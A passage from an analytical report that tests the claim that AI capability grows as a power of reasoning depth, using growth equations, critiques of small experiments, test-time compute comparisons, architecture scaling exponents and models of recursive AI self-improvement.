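(Eastwood calls them α and β, but this report already uses those letters for the exponents of parameters and data.) A squared relation is then the case q = 1/2. Eastwood presents the formula as a derivation from first principles and lists ten criteria for falsifying it. He also applies the principle to examples in AI and well beyond it: DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning; Google's quantum chip Willow; time crystals studied at New York University; and COGITATE, a neuroscience project on theories of consciousness.

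The same formula follows from a standard growth equation. Write U for capability and k for a constant that sets the pace:

dU/dR = k·U^q

With q = 0, every step adds the same amount. With q = 1/2, a system that is four times as capable gains twice as much per step, and with q = 1 it gains four times as much. Dividing both sides by U^q and integrating from a starting capability U₀ gives, for any q other than 1,

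U = [U₀^(1−q) + (1 − q)·k·R]^(1/(1−q))

When q is below 1 and R is large, the starting value hardly matters, and U grows as R^(1/(1−q)), which is the ARC relation. When q = 1, the formula for p divides by zero, and the solution is the exponential U₀·e^(kR). When q is above 1, the expression in brackets shrinks as R increases, and U becomes infinite when that expression reaches zero, at R = U₀^(1−q)/[(q − 1)k].

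The table uses U₀ = 1 and k = 1.

| q | Long-run power p | U at R = 10 | U at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (linear) | 11 | 101 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 21 | 557 |
| 1/2 | 2 (quadratic) | 36 | 2,601 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 81 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | none (exponential) | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| 1.1 | none | infinite | – |

The rows for 1/3 and 2/3 correspond to powers of 1.5 and 3.0, the ends of the interval from Eastwood's experiment on DeepSeek R1, which estimated a power of 2.24. A power of 2 is just one of the values in that interval, and by R = 100 the results at the two ends differ about 70-fold.

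The infinity at q above 1 comes from treating recursion as continuous. Real recursion happens in separate steps, and a system that adds U^q at each step stays finite after any number of them. With q = 2 and a start of 1, capability goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806, whereas the smooth equation already diverges at R = 1. Below that threshold the difference is milder but still noticeable. Ten separate steps give 11 for q = 0, 31 instead of 36 for q = 1/2, and 1,024 instead of 22,000 for q = 1. The long-run power for q below 1 is the same either way. (Models of AI systems that speed up AI research use a similar equation, with time in place of R.)

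### An exact square can look like something else

Even if q is exactly 1/2, a researcher who plots capability against R on logarithmic axes will not see a slope of 2 at first. With U₀ = 1 and k = 1, the solution is

U = (1 + R/2)²

This is a perfect square of R + 2, not of R. With these starting values, the local exponent for any q below 1 is pR/(p + R), which is only half of p when R equals p.

| R | U | Local exponent |
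|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 36 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2,601 | 1.96 |

Suppose someone measures this system at R = 1 and R = 10 and draws a straight line through the two points. Capability rises 16-fold, which implies a power of 1.20. The ARC relation then gives q = 0.17, about a third of the true value.

Someone running a short experiment could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take exponential growth for something close to a square. Exponential growth with k = 1 has a local exponent equal to R, so the exponent passes through 2 at R = 2. Between R = 1 and R = 3, capability grows 7.4-fold, for an apparent power of 1.8. The two give very different forecasts a few steps later.

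Fitting the full solution avoids part of this problem. It requires measuring U₀, before any recursion, and testing enough different depths to separate q from k. A pure power of R is a reliable summary only once R is large. In the example, the local exponent doesn't get within 5 percent of 2 until R = 38.

### What would justify singling out 2?

The exponent depends on the scale used to measure capability, so we have to choose that scale first. If capability is quadratic in R on one scale, its square root is linear in R and ranks systems in the same order. More generally, replacing capability U with U^s multiplies the exponent p by s. Compute and parameters don't have this problem because both are counts, whereas capability has no natural unit. A score that cannot exceed 100 percent also cannot follow a rising power law for long. A claim that "capability grows quadratically" is therefore incomplete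 without the measure of capability and a reason for using it.

With the scale settled, the best reason to prefer a square would be a derivation of q = 1/2. For example, suppose each step adds one reusable result, and capability is proportional to the number of pairs of results the system can combine. After R steps there are about R²/2 pairs, and the next step adds R more. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of capability, so q = 1/2 and p = 2. Attention is quadratic for the same reason, because it also counts pairs. If triples mattered instead, p would be 3 and q would be 2/3. This is only an illustration, and applying it to a real system would require evidence that the system improves by combining pairs.

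Even without a mechanism, measuring the exponent to within a narrow interval around 2 would also justify using the square over the measured range, though not necessarily beyond it. For example, an interval from 1.9 to 2.1 would put q between 0.47 and 0.52 and exclude linear and cubic growth.

Without either, leaving the exponent free is the more honest choice, but it makes the law harder to test. A fixed square predicts that doubling a large R quadruples capability, and one good experiment could refute it. If p may be anything from 1.5 to 3, doubling R multiplies capability by anything from 2.8 to 8. A law with a completely free p can be fitted to nearly any steady growth, so it predicts very little beforehand. The wide reach of the ARC Principle has a similar weakness. Finding a power law with its own exponent in each of four fields would not be much evidence of a shared mechanism, since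 power laws are common and arise in many ways.

The relation p = 1/(1 − q) can restore some predictive power if researchers measure q separately. They could take systems at several levels of capability, give each the same single extra step and compare the gains. If q is 1/2, doubling capability raises the gain by 41 percent. That value of q predicts a long-run power of 2, which a separate experiment with many steps could test. Computing q from the fitted p would not test the relation, because it would hold automatically.

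Such a prediction is less useful when q is larger. An error of 0.05 in q puts p between 1.8 and 2.2 when q is around 0.5, but between 6.7 and 20 when q is around 0.9.

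## Does capability grow as a power of the number of reasoning steps?

Longer reasoning usually makes a language model more accurate, but no well-supported measurement shows capability growing as the square of the number of steps. In several experiments, ten times as much reasoning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four, so the odds grow roughly as the 0.6 power of the amount of reasoning. The gains shrink as accuracy nears its ceiling. The only explicit claim of an exponent above 2 is based on 12 maths problems.

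### One long chain or many attempts

A trained model can spend extra compute on a question in two ways. In sequential reasoning it writes a longer chain, in which each step can build on the earlier ones. In parallel reasoning it produces several independent answers, and a vote or a checker picks one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a way to control the length of a chain. The experimenter inserts the end-of-reasoning marker to shorten the chain, or suppresses the marker and appends the word "Wait" to prolong it, which prompts the model to reconsider. Accuracy rose with the length of the chain, and forcing the model to continue two, four or six times extended the trend somewhat.

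Under the ARC Principle, only sequential reasoning counts as recursion, because it is the only kind in which the model works on its own earlier output. Most researchers count tokens instead of steps, which is easier but less exact, since 1,000 tokens may contain five steps or fifty.

### Eastwood's test on DeepSeek R1

The ARC Principle predicts a power above 1 for sequential reasoning and below 1 for parallel reasoning. Eastwood tested this with DeepSeek R1 on 12 competition-level maths problems. He reports a power of 2.24 for sequential reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 3.0, and about 0 for parallel reasoning. Sequential reasoning got 91.7 percent of the problems right with 412 tokens, while parallel reasoning got 66.7 percent right with 1,101 tokens.

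With 12 problems, those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 correct answers. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, gives a p-value of 0.32, so two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. A paired test is more suitable if both methods faced the same 12 problems. But even in the most favourable case, where sequential reasoning solved every problem the other method solved plus three more, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.25.

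The exponent is no better established. Its interval is too wide to establish that capability grows as the square of the number of steps. If accuracy grew as R^2.24, tripling the number of steps would take a model from one correct answer in 12 to all 12, and the law could not hold beyond that point. The odds of a correct answer have no such ceiling, but with 12 problems they jump from 5 to 11 to infinity as the last two errors disappear. Eastwood's abstract doesn't give the scale or the depths used to calculate the exponent, so other researchers can't recalculate 2.24 from it. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply.

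Eastwood describes the comparison as compute-matched, yet parallel reasoning used 2.7 times as many tokens and still lost. The extra tokens should have helped it, so the same result in a larger study would be impressive. But 412 tokens is very short for R1, which averaged about 6,000 tokens per answer when ARC Prize tested it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Although puzzles differ from maths problems, the gap suggests that the 12 problems were easy for R1 or that the count left out part of the reasoning.

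Eastwood also concludes that alignment properties embedded in a model's reasoning would scale with its capability, while external constraints would not. Correct answers to maths problems are not evidence for this conclusion. A test would need to measure how a model's behaviour on questions of values changes with longer reasoning.

### What many attempts can achieve

A parallel exponent near 0 is unsurprising if a majority vote picks the answer. Suppose a model makes 11 attempts at a problem, and all its wrong attempts give the same wrong answer.

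| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority vote is right | Perfect checker finds a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 69% |

Voting settles on the model's most common answer. Once that answer is clear, more votes don't change the result, and on hard problems they make a wrong result more certain. Real wrong answers often differ from one another, so voting works better in practice than in this example. With a perfect checker, one correct attempt is enough, so extra attempts keep helping. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, cite Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, kept rising with more samples, while voting and selection by a scoring model levelled off.

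Coverage can follow a power law even though the attempts are independent. For a problem that the model solves with probability u per attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − u)^n, which shrinks exponentially. A benchmark mixes problems with many different values of u. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of unsolved problems is exactly 1/(n + 1). If their density near zero is proportional to u^(b−1), the unsolved share falls roughly as

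unsolved share ∝ n^(−b)

With an exponent of b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the number of unsolved problems. The exponent describes how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. A clean power law in reasoning compute is therefore no evidence that the steps build on one another.

Because of the same mixture, later gains take many more attempts. If the remaining problems have success chances of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, each takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also notes that once the easy problems are solved, each new one often requires exponentially more compute, so performance levels off at practical amounts of compute.

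Many tasks have no perfect checker, and a poor selection method can discard correct attempts. Yang and colleagues gave five low-priced reasoning models 100 programming problems each. In one set-up, each model wrote three programs per problem and chose one to submit. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376, which was 8.6 percentage points worse on average than answering once. Most of the losses relative to a single answer occurred because the selection stage returned no usable choice. Picking the program that passed the most public test examples gave 453 correct submissions from the same programs, at a lower cost. An exponent fitted to the original scores would therefore have reflected the selection stage more than the value of extra attempts.

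### Comparisons at equal budgets

Several larger comparisons favour sequential reasoning, but by much less than Eastwood's exponents imply. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares sequential and parallel reasoning on competitive programming. A single answer took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34 percent of the time. With about 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and refinement reached 49 percent, and parallel generation reached 45 percent. Refinement led at every budget until its accuracy levelled off. Running up to 16 refined chains in parallel then raised accuracy further.

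The advantage extends to image generation and machine translation. *UniT* (2026) reports that four successive refinements matched the best of ten independent images, although the comparison leaves out the compute needed to check and select them. In machine translation, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) found a higher ceiling for sequential sampling in *Ladders in Chaos*, especially with few samples. They attribute part of the advantage to the model's earlier translations, which give it more text in the target language to work from.

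Other results favour parallel attempts. Yang and colleagues cite studies by Ghosal and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues in which a single chain of thought, beyond a certain length, did worse than parallel sampling with the same budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compares one long run with several shorter ones under fixed budgets. Parallel runs helped most on medical conversations and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. They helped least on tasks with a persistent environment, such as repairing software, because a fresh start discards the files and test results that an agent could otherwise build on.

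The ranking therefore depends on the task and the selector, and can also depend on how the experimenter prolongs the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports higher accuracy from continuous self-refinement than from budget forcing on a specially trained model, although both methods are sequential.

### Why accuracy follows an S-curve

Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute usually rises slowly, then faster, and then levels off. A mixture of easy and hard problems is enough to produce this shape. If each problem needs some minimum amount of compute, accuracy at a given budget is the share of problems whose minimum is within that budget. Few problems have a very low or very high minimum, so the curve is steepest in the middle.

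A common formula for such a curve is the log-sigmoid. For a score S and an amount of compute or time t,

S = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^b]

Here S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the point at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

S / (S_max − S) = (t/t_mid)^b

With a ceiling of 100 percent, the left side is the odds of a correct answer, so a log-sigmoid is an exact power law in the odds. The score itself has a local exponent of b·(1 − S/S_max), which starts near b, is b/2 at the midpoint and falls toward zero as the score approaches its ceiling. Capability measured by the odds can therefore grow as a power of reasoning compute indefinitely while accuracy levels off.

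OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, gives a rough value of b. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 20 to 80 percent as compute at answer time grew a hundredfold. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold increase, so b is about 0.60. Several other reasoning models show a similar slope on AIME and ARC-AGI-1.

The companion chart for reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for correct answers, has about half that slope. A hundredfold increase in this training compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times the compute. Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of longer chains of reasoning, so the benefits of compute used in training and in answering overlap.

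The table gives b for these and other cases, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. The o3-preview row is for an early OpenAI system that combined search with repeated sampling. ARC Prize describes the number of samples as a setting separate from reasoning effort, and notes that combining such methods raises accuracy but sharply lowers efficiency.

| Resource and task | Increase | Accuracy | Exponent of the odds, b |
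|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, o1, AIME | 100× | 20% to 80% | 0.60 |
| Longer reasoning, o1, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.1× | 20.5% to 35% | 0.64 |
| Refinement, competitive programming | 2.7× | 34% to 49% | 0.64 |
| Parallel attempts, competitive programming | 2.7× | 34% to 45% | 0.47 |
| More search and sampling, o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 170× | 75.7% to 87.5% | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement-learning compute, o1, AIME | 100× | 33% to 66% | 0.30 |

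Each value comes from two points on a curve, so the close agreement among the first three rows is partly luck. The values also depend on the assumed maximum score. For example, if o1 could never exceed 90 percent on AIME, the first exponent would be 0.72. Even so, all six values are far below the claimed 2.24. If the odds grew with that power, going from 20 to 80 percent would take only 3.4 times as much reasoning, or 6.3 times as much at 1.5, the low end of Eastwood's interval, whereas the o1 chart shows a factor of about 100.

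When the recursion power p is below 1, the ARC relation gives a negative feedback exponent q. With p = 0.6, q is −0.67. Each step would then add less as the system became more capable, and doubling the odds would cut the next step's gain by more than a third. Recursive improvement usually suggests the opposite, a reinforcing feedback. However, the calculation treats tokens as steps, so it doesn't rule out a higher power for better-defined steps.

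### EdgeBench's log-sigmoid law

The most detailed S-curve fit uses hours of work rather than tokens. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave AI agents 134 long tasks, including software engineering, scientific data analysis and formal proofs. Five models attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time. The agents could test their own work and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback. For each model, a log-sigmoid explained at least 99.7 percent of the variance in the average score over time. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point out of 100.

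That is a good forecast, but it covers less than a doubling of time. The log-sigmoid fitted only slightly better than three other S-curves, with a typical error of 0.390 points against 0.398 to 0.404. A straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717, but it had one constant fewer. The data give good support for the levelling-off, but not for the exact formula or the power law in the odds that comes with it.

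Individual tasks looked much less regular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some setbacks. The fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more tasks. The team explains the average curve by dividing each task into units of score, where completed units make related ones easier to complete. In the simplest case, where every unit helps every other equally, the completed share x follows

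dx/d(ln t) = b·x·(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because few completed units can help, and slow at the end because few units are left. The equation's solution is the log-sigmoid. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, the same increase in the odds takes more hours each time. In the theory, earlier results contribute to later progress, and the team found that continuous experience worked better than independent restarts. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a similar average curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to confirm the mechanism.

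The same models can be at different points on the S-curve for different benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger token budgets than usual. The average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, rose by 11.7 percentage points when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, it rose by only 0.3 points with a budget more than 600 times larger. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

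### Steps that must come in order

For some tasks, parallel attempts cannot replace a long chain of reasoning steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that parts of mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making consist of steps that each need the result of the previous one. If a calculation takes a hundred such steps, running a thousand copies of a model for ten steps each will not complete it.

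*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) tested models on small computer programs that have to be followed in order, because they contain instructions to skip ahead and whether a line runs depends on the results of earlier lines. Transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, failed abruptly once the chain of dependent steps grew too long. A one-layer LSTM, which processes its input strictly in sequence, handled much longer chains. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit, because every new token passes through all the layers again.

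On such a task, accuracy stays at the level of guessing until the chain is long enough and then jumps, so it doesn't grow as a smooth power of R. Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 300 steps 5 percent of the time.

Keiblinger did find a power law for a related quantity. He trained a model with LSTM layers to predict the next keystroke in reconstructed programming sessions. With the parameter count fixed, loss fell as a power of the length of the sessions used in training. The exponent rose early in training and then levelled off. This law concerns the length of training examples, so we can't assume its exponent holds for reasoning at answer time.

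### When longer reasoning hurts

Revision helps only if a model corrects more answers than it spoils. Yang and colleagues express this with three quantities: the initial accuracy a, the fraction r of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the fraction d of right answers that it ruins. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)·r − a·d

which is positive only when a is below r/(r + d). If a model corrects 20 percent of its wrong answers and ruins 5 percent of its right ones, revision helps below an accuracy of 80 percent and hurts above it.

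Repeating the revision with the same r and d gives a simple model of recursion. Each round multiplies the distance from 80 percent by 0.75. Starting from 50 percent, accuracy rises to 57.5 percent, then 63.1, and reaches about 78 after ten rounds. Because accuracy approaches the 80 percent ceiling exponentially, the local exponent in R eventually falls toward zero. For a power law to continue, the model would have to become better at correcting errors, or less likely to introduce them, with each round.

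Extra reasoning can lower performance, including on tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carry out 160 tasks in simulated apps, where each action could change the environment. It completed 78 in ordinary runs, but only 55 when it reviewed its progress after every two turns. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Kapoor and colleagues in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. In translation, Wu and colleagues found that sequential sampling made the text more fluent but could make it less accurate at large budgets.

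Many published curves can't show this kind of harm. The EdgeBench scores and the main results of McFadyen and colleagues count only the best result so far, so a later mistake never lowers them. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

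## How much do variable exponents change a capability forecast?

The measured differences in training exponent between current transformer designs would change a capability forecast by a few months. The exponent that describes how strongly better AI speeds up AI research matters far more. If AI fully automated that research, current estimates would allow anything from linear progress to growth that in theory becomes infinite within months.

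### From compute to useful work

A forecaster who starts from training compute needs a scaling law to predict loss, a second fitted curve to predict benchmark scores from loss, and some evidence of how scores relate to real work. If the scaling law's exponent γ changes along the curve, or if its floor is wrong, the error carries through to every later step.

Chen and colleagues tested the first two steps on their 7.4-billion-parameter model. Their predictions from smaller runs came within 0.002 of its loss on benchmark answers and within 0.003 of its CORE score. This is one successful test on an average over 22 tasks, so it is weak evidence about individual tasks or much longer extrapolations.

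Architecture can also change how loss relates to scores. The growth design's multiplier was 1.8 when measured by loss but 2.5 to 3.5 when measured by CORE scores, because it scored slightly better than a standard transformer with the same loss. In contrast, the MLP-Mixer models that Tay and colleagues trained got lower benchmark scores as their loss improved. Applying a loss multiplier directly to scores can therefore make a forecast too low or too high.

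Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, so the same improvement in loss raises a score more in the middle of the curve than near either end. Suppose a score rises from 20 to 80 percent when the reducible loss halves. The odds of a correct answer grow 16-fold, so they vary as the inverse fourth power of the reducible loss. Chen and colleagues project a compute multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 11 percent less reducible loss. On this benchmark, that reduction would raise a score of 50 percent to 61 percent, but a score of 5 percent only to 8 percent and a score of 95 percent only to 97 percent.

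The step from scores to real work is harder to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to make it easier by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This is closer to practical use than a percentage score, but a small gain in reliability can produce a large gain in time horizon. Suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate as it works. If its chance of getting through an hour without one rises from 93.3 to 99.3 percent, its time horizon rises from 10 hours to 100.

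Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, considers the extreme case. A system with perfect reliability on the kind of task in the benchmark would have an infinite horizon, yet it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, draws a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work.

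### What a growing multiplier is worth in time

We can convert a compute multiplier into a head start if we know how fast compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose design has a multiplier of 1.8 reaches a given loss five months before an otherwise equal competitor. With a multiplier of 2.7, the head start is a little over eight months. The better exponent that Chen and colleagues report would therefore lengthen the head start by about three and a half months as compute grows from 1.2 × 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

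The projection is uncertain even if both power laws hold up to 10^25 FLOP. If each exponent has a standard error of 0.001 and the multiplier of 1.8 is exact, the 95 percent range for the projected multiplier at 10^25 FLOP is roughly 2.2 to 3.4. That is a head start of six and a half to ten months. An error in the loss floor or a bend in either curve could widen the range.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

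The exponent matters much more in comparisons with older architectures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small transformer and found that most contributed less than a factor of two. Improvements also overlapped. In a small-scale test, moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

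They then trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, and assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats for all of them. The compute exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements mostly affected the coefficient. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

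Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers that divide compute as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, 3.7 to the move to Chinchilla's split, and 2.6 to everything else. The product is about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as this product.

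The published constants roughly reproduce the total, but only if the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is for the transformer. An LSTM would then need about 3,600 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the budget is for the LSTM, a transformer can reach the same loss with about 1/365 of the compute. The two factors differ tenfold because they compare the designs at different losses. They would be the same if the exponents were equal, so anyone who quotes a multiplier for designs with different exponents has to state which design's budget it refers to.

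The extrapolation is also very long. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The table shows how this changes the total and includes the other multipliers for comparison. The last column assumes compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

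| Comparison | Compute multiplier | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Growth design over standard transformer, 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 | 5 months |
| Growth design over standard transformer, projected to 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 | 8 months |
| 2023 methods over LSTM, exponent gap 25% smaller | 485 | 4.4 years |
| 2023 methods over LSTM, as fitted | 3,360 | 5.8 years |
| 2023 methods over LSTM, exponent gap 25% larger | 35,860 | 7.4 years |

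The error bars on the fitted exponents are at most 0.001, much smaller than the 25 percent change of about 0.0065. But the error bars don't account for errors from poor tuning, and hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap. Their LSTMs had one layer at every size, while their transformers became deeper as they grew. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse and had a lower exponent.

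There is also evidence against their explanation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested versions of its law in which the exponents could improve over time. The changes were tiny, and a version in which only the exponents improved predicted held-out models about as well as a law with no algorithmic progress. However, newer models are usually larger too, so it is hard to use a fit to published models to distinguish methods that improve with time from methods whose advantage grows with scale.

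A stronger objection comes from measuring progress toward a fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, between 2019 and 2026. Growing budgets cannot explain that figure because the target stays the same, and neither can the switch to transformers, because GPT-2 already was one. Much of the gain probably came from better data and training recipes, which Gundlach and colleagues mostly did not test.

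If efficiency gains depend on scale, measured progress depends on the reference architecture. For example, if a series of mixture-of-experts transformers is trained with ever more compute, their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, even without any new inventions, but stays at a factor of two relative to dense transformers. A forecaster who extends the trend measured against LSTMs is partly counting compute growth twice, once as compute and once as better algorithms. If compute stopped growing, that part of the trend would stop too.

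### A steeper trend without a better exponent

Forecasters often plot capability against time instead of compute. Such a plot cannot show a scaling exponent, because its slope also depends on how fast the inputs grew.

Lu calculates how much the reducible loss falls in five years, given a fixed exponent of 0.063 and a constant supply of power and hardware. If hardware and software efficiency doesn't improve, accumulated compute grows linearly and the loss falls by 11 percent. If efficiency doubles every two years, the loss falls by 16 percent, and if it doubles every 16 months, by 18 percent. The calculation uses no new measurements, but it shows that progress can speed up while the relation between compute and loss, including its exponent, stays the same.

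The faster recent trend in METR's time horizons could easily be mistaken for a better exponent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Training compute that grows 4.1-fold a year doubles about every 179 days. Dividing 179 by each doubling time suggests that the horizon grew as compute to the power 0.9 over the whole series and to the power 2.0 since 2024. These exponents could be misread as evidence that capability used to grow roughly in proportion to compute and now grows as its square.

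That calculation assumes all progress came from training compute, but since 2024 developers have also put much more into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If the exponent had stayed at 0.9, all inputs combined, including better algorithms, would have had to grow about 22-fold a year to produce the same trend. Without separate measurements of those inputs, the trend could be explained by a change in the exponent, growth in inputs other than training compute, or both.

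The recent slope is uncertain. METR (March 2026) corrected its method, reducing its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. METR (May 2026) considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit.

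Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress on this index sped up once and has been steady since.

The same progress can be linear on the index and exponential in time horizons. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings rise roughly linearly. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. If horizons double every four months while the index gains 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points.

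### When AI improves AI

So far, the inputs to AI progress have come from outside the equation. If AI systems do part of the research, progress also depends on how capable they already are. The growth equation for recursion depth can serve as a simple model, with time in place of steps and A for capability:

dA/dt = k·A^q

With a feedback exponent of q, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes the same time as the last for q = 1 (exponential growth), 93 percent as long for q = 1.1 and half as long for q = 2.

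For any q above 1, the doubling times have a finite sum, so A becomes infinite at a finite time. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show that A diverges by that time if it grows at least as fast as the equation specifies. An exponent of 2 is therefore only one of the values that cause divergence. It shouldn't be confused with quadratic growth over time, which corresponds to q = 1/2 and stays finite at any finite time.

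Measuring capability on a different scale changes q, but often doesn't change whether A diverges. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. A percentage score can't become infinite, but it may reach 100 at that date. Ord points out that a singularity in time horizons could mean only that such a score reaches 100.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate whether the feedback would accelerate. They consider AI systems that can do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software reduces the compute each system needs, so more of them can work at once, but each further improvement is harder to find.

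They summarise the balance in one number, the returns to research r (unrelated to the r that counts loops), which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much new research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers can do that research in the same time.

The value of r determines q in the growth equation. Reaching a software level A takes cumulative effort proportional to A^(1/r), and with AI doing the work, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. Combining the two gives

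q = 2 − 1/r

In this model, q approaches 2 only as the returns become infinite. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and, like Eth and Davidson's chart, ignores duplicated work among researchers.

| Returns r | Feedback exponent q | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 3 doublings in the first year |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 5 doublings in the first year |
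| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 12 doublings in the first year |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.71 | Infinite after 3.4 months |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.59 | Infinite after 2.5 months |

Eth and Davidson consider an estimate from image recognition the most relevant. Epoch compared gains in training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards, by up to a factor of two each, for post-training techniques and for new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't include. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

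They lower r to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains occurred while hardware was growing. The new range corresponds to q between 0 and 1.5, so it includes both linear growth and divergence. Even at the low end, software would improve quickly at first, by about 30-fold in the first year with r = 0.7.

The estimates rely on a count of researchers, which is a rough proxy for research effort, and on upward adjustments that are matters of judgement. The image-recognition figure measures training efficiency, but the feedback in the model comes from running more AI systems.

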